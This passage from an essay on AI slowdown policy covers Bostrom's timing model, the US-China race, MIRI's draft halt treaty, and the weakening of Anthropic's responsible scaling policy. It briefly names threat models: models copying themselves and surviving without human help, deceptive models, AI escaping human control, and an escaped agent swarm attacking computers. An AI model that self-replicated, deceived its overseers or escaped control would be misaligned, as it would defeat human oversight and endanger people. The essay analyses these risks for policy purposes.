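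Some people go further and argue that developers should use up any overhang, or unused potential, as soon as possible so that progress stays smooth. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that using up an overhang itself makes AI more capable. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when they reason step by step. Once the method became widely known, companies trained models to use it. The delay had slowed progress considerably. This is a good reply, and it narrows the overhang objection to a reason for ending a slowdown gradually and limiting more than training runs.

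### The lives that delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each day of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out how long people now alive should want to wait. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and raise that to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it,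 launching gives them a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if superintelligence is launched today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay in years is

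*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the results:

| Chance of disaster today | Falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

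A long delay makes sense only if the initial danger is high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay and AI becomes barely any safer. If it progresses very fast, a short delay is enough.

The results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's figure of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but the real number is about 60 million, or 0.75%. Carlsmith uses the lower figure and thinks Bostrom's is significantly too high. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 8 months with his death rate and about 11 years with 0.75%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But for delays of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is closer to the truth.

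Carlsmith also suggests a simpler test. He counts the 0.75% of people who die each year and assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The test also counts against holding AI back indefinitely over a risk of 1% or less, because there would soon be too little risk left to remove.

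Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet born. If their lives count, extinction is far worse than a late cure. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, in that case, even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people was correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

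Even among existing people, delay would harm some more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. A healthy young person in a rich country who calls for a ten-year pause is asking others to bear most of the harm. This is a serious objection to long pauses, even if a short one is clearly worthwhile.

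What people would lose from a delay also depends on which systems they give up. Anthony Aguirre's Keep The Future Human argues that society can get huge benefits from specialised systems, general ones that only answer questions, and AI at human level, without building superintelligence. Carlsmith hopes so too, but expects people to lose more than Aguirre thinks. Many supporters of pacing also want less of a slowdown than the word suggests. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the one at the time. Cures would then come later than under full acceleration, but sooner than if AI kept improving at its 2026 rate.

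### When a slowdown is worth most

A month of slower development would lead to about the same number of deaths whenever it happened, but the safety gained may depend on the timing. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is nearly ready to become superintelligent, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities in their safety work. He imagines very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out. In most versions of his model with such a windfall, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years once developers have that system. If safety tests keep failing, the pause should last longer.

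An early slowdown could also use up political support, which Bostrom lists among many ways a pause can backfire. People may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. If nobody heeds the call to pause and no disaster follows, those who made it lose credibility.

When Anthropic proposed a pause in June 2026, Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) recalled the warning in the 2023 letter and observed that "humans are still around" and that unemployment was only 4.3%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible people became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says it was clear even then that a backlash was inevitable.

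The Internet Governance Project's argument is poor, because three years of survival are little evidence about systems that nobody had yet built, but voters may still find it persuasive. Some support for slowing down did remain after the 2023 letter, though. By September 2026 more than 1,200 employees and the heads of several leading companies had asked for some form of slowdown. Bostrom notes that a failed call can even help if governments respond by paying for more safety research instead.

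The case for waiting depends on people slowing down when the time comes. Suppose a month's slowdown several years before the danger lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a month's slowdown just before it lowers the chance by 0.5 points. The late month is worth five times as much if it is certain to happen. If there is only a 10% chance that companies and governments will slow down in time, the late month is worth 0.05 points on average, half as much as the early one.

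There are good reasons to doubt that the preparations for a pause will be finished in time. Nobody knows exactly which model will be dangerous, and if AI is doing the research, the most useful period for a pause may last only weeks. Inspectors, laws and ways to monitor chips take years to prepare. Carlsmith adds that the world may become more dangerous in the meantime, as AI makes biological weapons easier to build, which is a reason for any pause to come earlier.

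Carlsmith wants people to start "building the brakes" now, even if they don't need to use them yet. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning a fast approach followed by a pause at the end. In some versions of his model, it is best to speed up the approach so that the benefits come sooner. That would be sensible if the final pause were certain, but in practice it leaves less time to prepare the inspections and agreements that the pause depends on.

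Those who thought 2023 was too early for a delay also need to say when it would no longer be too early. If Amodei is right that AI research is already speeding itself up and that a very destructive swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, the months when extra time would be most valuable have probably begun.

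## Whether slowing down would give the lead to China

Many people who accept that extra time could make AI safer still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to carry on. On 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading companies endorsed pacing. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley replied the same day that a slowdown would only let adversaries catch up. This objection applies mainly to the United States slowing down alone, but people who expect China to cheat also raise it against a joint slowdown.

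### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made one of the best-known versions of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He warns that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely. He also thinks China could become competitive once its leaders take the technology seriously, especially if American companies remain easy to steal from.

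People fear an authoritarian victory more than an ordinary defeat because it might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. A ruler whose AI did those jobs would depend on far fewer people.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead is good for safety too. If two countries are nearly level, each has to rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear that the other will finish first, whereas a country that is a few months ahead can stop and fix problems. On this view, going fast now makes it possible to be cautious later. But the leader has to be willing to give up its lead for the sake of safety just when it seems closest to its goal.

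Amodei used to favour a similar strategy, which he called an "entente". Tegmark (2024) quotes him in *The Hopium Wars* as proposing that democracies scale up AI quickly, protect their own supply of chips and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported them, until their opponents were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a co-written Wall Street Journal op-ed, Amodei (2025) again urged the United States to establish a "historic advantage" through faster development and strong export controls.

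His company still holds much of this view. In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, describes the paper's two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead, and in the other, China stays level with it, which results in "authoritarian AI leadership". ChinAI accuses Anthropic of being more confident in these beliefs than the facts justify.

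People who want to win first also doubt that an agreement would hold. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a secret training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. If a small lead could turn into permanent power, each side would have a strong motive to cheat and would strongly suspect the other of cheating.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted a slower pace, but he thought the slowdown would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slowed down by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If American companies are six months ahead and China does not slow down, they can wait six months in total, all at once or a month at a time, but not six months before every new model.

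### How large the lead is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Hassabis estimated the gap at about six months, according to the LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Soares runs, guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

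America's lead in computing power is much larger. Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that America had about ten times as much as China and thought this amounted to a lead of one to two years. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. If the US government let companies sell advanced chips to China freely, the United States would add only about twice as much.

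These figures are more than a year old, and chip policy has since changed. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the limits and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

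Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Chinese commentators answer that more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). Alexander finds this unconvincing because China already intends to make its own chips and would keep doing so even if it could buy American ones. By his account, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and hope to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner.

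If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, a six-month gap between models is surprisingly small. This may be because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than train models, or because Chinese companies save effort by copying.

### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimates that the safety rules people were asking for in 2025 would cost American developers only 1 to 2% of what they spend on training. He was referring to laws like California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities such as hacking infrastructure, and protect whistleblowers.

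His calculation starts with the budgets of METR and a similar non-profit, Apollo Research, which he guessed were $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar tests itself. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, independent audits and technology to verify where chips are. A developer that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger.

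Under Alexander's conversion of computing power into time, a 2% loss of computing power would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days. If he is wrong by a factor of ten, the lead would shrink by one to two months. Some of the rules could also help the United States stay ahead. Companies that protect their models from theft make them harder for Chinese spies to steal, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle.

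This is a good answer to people who say that any safety law will lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown. Alexander left out a pause because most of its supporters want China to join it. Since then, Amodei has suggested that developers might wait 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. One such wait would last at least fourteen times as long as the delay from the rules Alexander considered. Whether the United States could wait several times and still keep its lead depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

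### If followers copy the leader

A follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. Let *s* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. If the leader waits *d* months, the follower still makes (1 − *s*)*d* months of progress on its own, and the lead shrinks by that amount. The table assumes a six-month lead and counts each 90-day wait as three months.

| Share of progress copied (*s*) | Lead lost per wait | Waits that use up the lead |
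|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 months | just under 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 months | 8 |

If the follower copied everything, the leader could wait as long as it liked.

The formula assumes that copying stops as soon as the leader stops advancing. But a follower six months behind can still learn from six months of published ideas and released models, so it might close much of the gap at its usual speed and slow down only when it had little left to copy. Copying therefore makes catching up easier than overtaking. This weakens Amodei's argument somewhat, since he is worried about Chinese projects pulling ahead, but it does little to reassure anyone who thinks the United States needs a clear lead.

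The result also depends on what the leader delays. If a company sells its new model to the public and delays only using it for research, rivals can train on the model's answers during the delay.

Nobody seems to have measured *s*. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The essay *America First* (2026) argues that Chinese developers may depend on American models so much that the United States could slow everyone down by slowing itself. Its author is confident that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, borrows something from American models. But the essay also credits Chinese researchers with several techniques that American companies now use, and admits that its argument is speculation.

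So *s* is probably well above zero and below one, which is consistent with anywhere from two waits to eight or more. It could also fall as a slowdown went on, because a Chinese company with less to copy would have a reason to spend more on its own research. *America First* proposes measuring how much Chinese models derive from American ones, which would take little effort given how much depends on the answer.

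### Whether winning is worth the risk

Tegmark thinks the size of the lead matters little because winning would be a disaster. In *The Hopium Wars* he argues that if the West scales up AI quickly, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. Like Grace, he calls this a suicide race, because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it. The first to finish would then lose control of it, and everyone would lose.

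Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI could escape human control, but unlike him, they think they could probably prevent it. Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, because a company that lost the race would want the winner to use its plan.

One commenter on the essay thought the real dispute was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%. Even if these guesses are wrong, they show how two people can agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about racing. If racing raises the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of permanent dictatorship by 30 points,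 it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship is more than a third as bad as extinction. If it lowers the chance of dictatorship by only 5 points, it is worthwhile only for someone who thinks dictatorship is more than twice as bad as extinction.

Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI" as fast as possible, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and nobody could build AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe enough. The United States and China would then have a reason to harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

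One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, whereas an uncontrollable AI endangers everybody. Strict American standards would not protect Americans from a Chinese system, so each country would need the other's standards to be strict from the start. Another commenter told Tegmark that the only winning move is "agreement", which is different from not playing.

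Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading in AI would secure, which capabilities the leader must be ahead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and allies also matter. If AI is powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

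Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing does not serve any country's interests, even its purely selfish ones. They give three reasons.

One argument against racing is that it is more dangerous than its supporters think, because it makes nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less likely to succeed. The nuclear danger comes from the promise of a decisive victory, since a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent superiority might attack while it still could.

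They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. This is plausible if the loser has nuclear weapons and is only a few months behind, but less so if AI can improve itself very quickly, since a few months might then be enough to find a way around the loser's defences. The first two arguments are a problem for supporters of racing, because the more decisive they expect victory to be, the more they should fear that the other side will attack to prevent it. Still, an advantage well short of domination could be valuable, for instance in defending against cyberattacks.

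Their third argument is that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the expected benefits of racing at a much lower risk. This argument matters most for policy, because an American president who accepted the first two but saw no way to restrain China might race anyway.

Grace observes that a rival who fears the same disaster could propose slowing down together. Americans who worry about superintelligence often imagine that the Chinese government understands the technology's power well enough to race for it but doesn't understand the danger. A government that understood both might prefer an agreement to slow down.

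It is unclear how far China's leaders understand the dangers of superintelligence or the advantage of building it first. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the heads of the American companies. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they would be more alarmed about being one to two years behind. If he is right, they have little reason either to propose a slowdown or to gamble everything on getting there first. But if the United States suddenly sped up, that could lead them to race before they recognize the danger.

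### What an agreement would need

The most detailed draft agreement for an international halt comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They want other countries to join because they think an agreement between only those two would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

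The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To check that members complied, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips, as in the *AI 2040* plan. It would use sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence work, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show what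 the chips were doing.

Like any limit on chips, this one would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, close to the rate Carlsmith cites. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. After two years of better algorithms, the same chips could get the same result in about five months. A single discovery could weaken the limit faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress by the same estimate.

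The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. The research ban is the part of the agreement most open to abuse, and a government could hide a dozen good researchers more easily than a large data centre.

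The most likely cheats are a member government with a secret project and a country that never joined. A member might also break the agreement openly, and could do so quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips might give other countries a decade's warning, but it would end most of the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on sanctions, with stronger measures to disrupt a project if sanctions failed. They admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build their own.

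The draft also assumes that no existing AI can do much of the research needed to build a better one. If such a system exists, banning new training is not enough. Inspectors also have to control how people use the models they already have. METR's finding that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic suggests this assumption is already failing. An agreement signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the one Scher and colleagues designed in 2025.

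They acknowledge that the agreement might last for decades and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also say that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding limits later.

### Why the country behind might accept

A country that expects to lose the AI race has a good reason to stop it. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that developers agree on a minimum time between major releases, starting with an extra two weeks and growing to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A Chinese company that is months behind would lose little by waiting a few more weeks, while an American leader would lose more. Outsiders could check release dates without inspections, but they couldn't see what a company was doing with an unreleased model. A company could therefore obey the rule and keep racing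 by using such a model to speed up its research.

The post compares this with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the post, the Soviets were slightly behind when the talks began and preferred a freeze, which would preserve a small American advantage, to a race they might lose badly.

The 1972 SALT agreement let the Soviet Union keep more land-based missile launchers than the United States, which was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, so each side could believe it was not accepting second place. The agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not warheads per missile, so both countries kept adding warheads. An AI agreement that restricted chips or release dates but ignored algorithms could fail in the same way.

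Peter Salib is less optimistic about a freeze. In Lawfare's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. He thinks Washington will get both sides to slow down only if it is ready to threaten China with trade restrictions, which he calls "trade throttling". *America First* also notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

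These views are compatible. A country that is behind may prefer a freeze to a race it expects to lose, but it would rather have a deal that lets it catch up, so it has good reason to hold out for one. The terms would therefore probably have to give China something besides safety, such as gradual movement toward equality or access to chips for approved uses. People who want a decisive American lead refuse to offer such terms.

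### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The Associated Press's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported that some experts still considered these steps important.

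Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

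So far, the two governments have agreed to talk about the dangers of the race, but none of these agreements limits the AI models either country may train. They resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, and an incident channel could be useful if a swarm of AI agents escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said in November that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

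## Promises to stop under stated conditions

A company can promise to stop without waiting for a treaty or a law. It usually does this through a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or slow down if a stated danger appears. The commitment has four parts: a level of capability that would be dangerous, a test that shows when a model is getting close to it, a safeguard the company must have ready by then, and a promise to stop if the safeguard isn't ready. A ferry operator makes a similar promise if it agrees to check the wind before each crossing and to stay in port above 40 knots unless the ship has a second engine.

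AI companies put these promises in their scaling policies. *Responsible scaling practices*, by ARC Evals (later METR), calls these policies responsible scaling policies, or RSPs.

### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a range of capabilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use in making a biological weapon. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, roughly one causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving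 without human help.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that hackers without government backing were unlikely to steal it. It could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and failed.

A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test whenever a model's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to detect warning signs at a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger starts at 600 units, for example, the tests should detect warning signs at 100. In the worst case, a model passes at 99 units and Anthropic doesn't test again until 396. Effective computing power could still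 grow by about half before the model became dangerous, which gives the evaluators time to finish. But this works only if Anthropic knows roughly where the danger starts, and the company admitted that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards were ready, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and examine the model. If the company decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

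Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and said it would use it only in consultation with governments. But the company could avoid pausing more easily by amending the policy, which required its board's approval after consultation with a group of trustees.

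### The dispute of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the idea on LessWrong in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably knows what should end it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. Anyone without such a condition, in his view, wants a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but thought unrealistic for the time being. He also thought companies would accept strict rules for future models more readily than for current ones, because they would be giving up possible profits rather than present ones.

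Hubinger described how this might succeed but didn't predict that it would. Companies would adopt RSPs and governments would turn them into law. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand models well enough to tell whether they were deceptive. A company that couldn't show that it understood its next model this well would have to stop scaling and move people to the research. He expected governments to cope well when 80% of an industry had committed to a standard and the rest were rushing ahead without it.

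In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky supported RSPs as a compromise. He would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause, but others thought the danger was distant, manageable, or less important than staying ahead of other countries. They might still agree that certain test results would justify a pause, and everyone could argue later about which results. He feared that campaigning for an immediate pause might produce a bad partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. He also warned that governments might think RSPs were enough. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

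The sharpest criticism came from Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he complained that Anthropic had never said how much risk it would accept. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. Some of the forecasters and safety researchers Campos asked put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 system causing extinction above 1%, and as high as 5%. He wrote that at that level, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name for the policy.

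Campos also attacked the "white knight clause", his name for ARC Evals' suggestion that companies could reserve the right to continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead. He argued that every AI company thinks it is one of the good ones, so such a clause cancels the commitment. Anthropic's emergency exception was a weaker version of the clause. Campos didn't expect companies to adopt ambitious policies unless governments made them, and he thought there was too little time for weak policies to develop into good laws.

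Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and said that what mattered was their effect on legislation. So neither man thought voluntary promises would be enough, but they disagreed about whether such promises would help governments to act or give them an excuse not to.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The policy did work once, roughly as its supporters had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were below the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so it did not need to pause. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January, believes the policy was the reason Anthropic became so good at blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That work had required many busy teams to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal.

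But Anthropic had also been loosening the details, as its own list of changes shows. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin and allowed six months between tests instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. In May, the month it turned on ASL-3, it narrowed the range of insiders whose thefts its security measures had to prevent. It gave a reason for each change, for instance that testing every three months had left its staff little time to improve the tests. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Still, the changes mostly support Campos's doubt that companies would make their policies more ambitious over time.

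In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The version dated 24 February 2026 does not include that commitment.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic recommends safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
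| What Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do | Meet the requirements of each safety level | Publish safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months |
| How rivals' behaviour matters | Only in an extreme emergency | It determines whether Anthropic promises to delay |

Besides its worry that less careful developers would set the pace, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies were finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the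 highest requirements. The research organisation RAND says that stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote more frankly that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. He thought it would be a mistake for one company to pause alone, because some rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also believed the promise distorted people's judgement, because admitting a model was dangerous would have had such drastic consequences for the company.

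That last problem affects any company that both runs the test and faces the consequences of failing it. Two solutions are to remove those consequences or to have someone else run the test. Anthropic has moved some way towards the latter by promising outside reviews of its risk reports, though it requires them only for much more capable models.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal of RSPs. He points out that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses and treated the policies as a route to regulation. He also says he always expected big changes to such a new kind of document, but he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

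One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold the company accountable. Karnofsky was surprised that people making this complaint gave so few specifics about who had promised what.

Anthropic's own statements support the commenter. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, but readers would have expected it to adjust the tests and safeguards, not to drop the promise itself. It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise, even if it had good reasons and announced the change openly.

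The 2023 predictions have a mixed record. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, as Hubinger had hoped. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, now require large developers to have safety frameworks. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that the European code also directs companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But a law that makes a company follow its own policy is only as strict as the policy, which the company can rewrite. Hubinger said in the same discussion that his case had always depended on regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely to be passed in the form needed.

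Campos was right that competition would become the reason for not stopping, although Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the emergency exception. His extinction estimates are harder to judge, because even if the risk were 5% a year, the world would have had a better than 90% chance of surviving the year and a half since Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards.

The change is most awkward for Karnofsky's 2023 argument that, if political support for strict regulation was lacking, it would be a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses. Such support was lacking in 2026, and he helped remove the best-known conditional pause. He could reply that a promise by one company is not an industry standard, but that was also true when he was promoting the idea.

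### OpenAI's and Meta's promises, and Senator Sanders's letter

OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company set two thresholds. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and would need safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability could open entirely new routes and would need safeguards during development. The company also said it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, which is close to the clause Campos had objected to. In the same year, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

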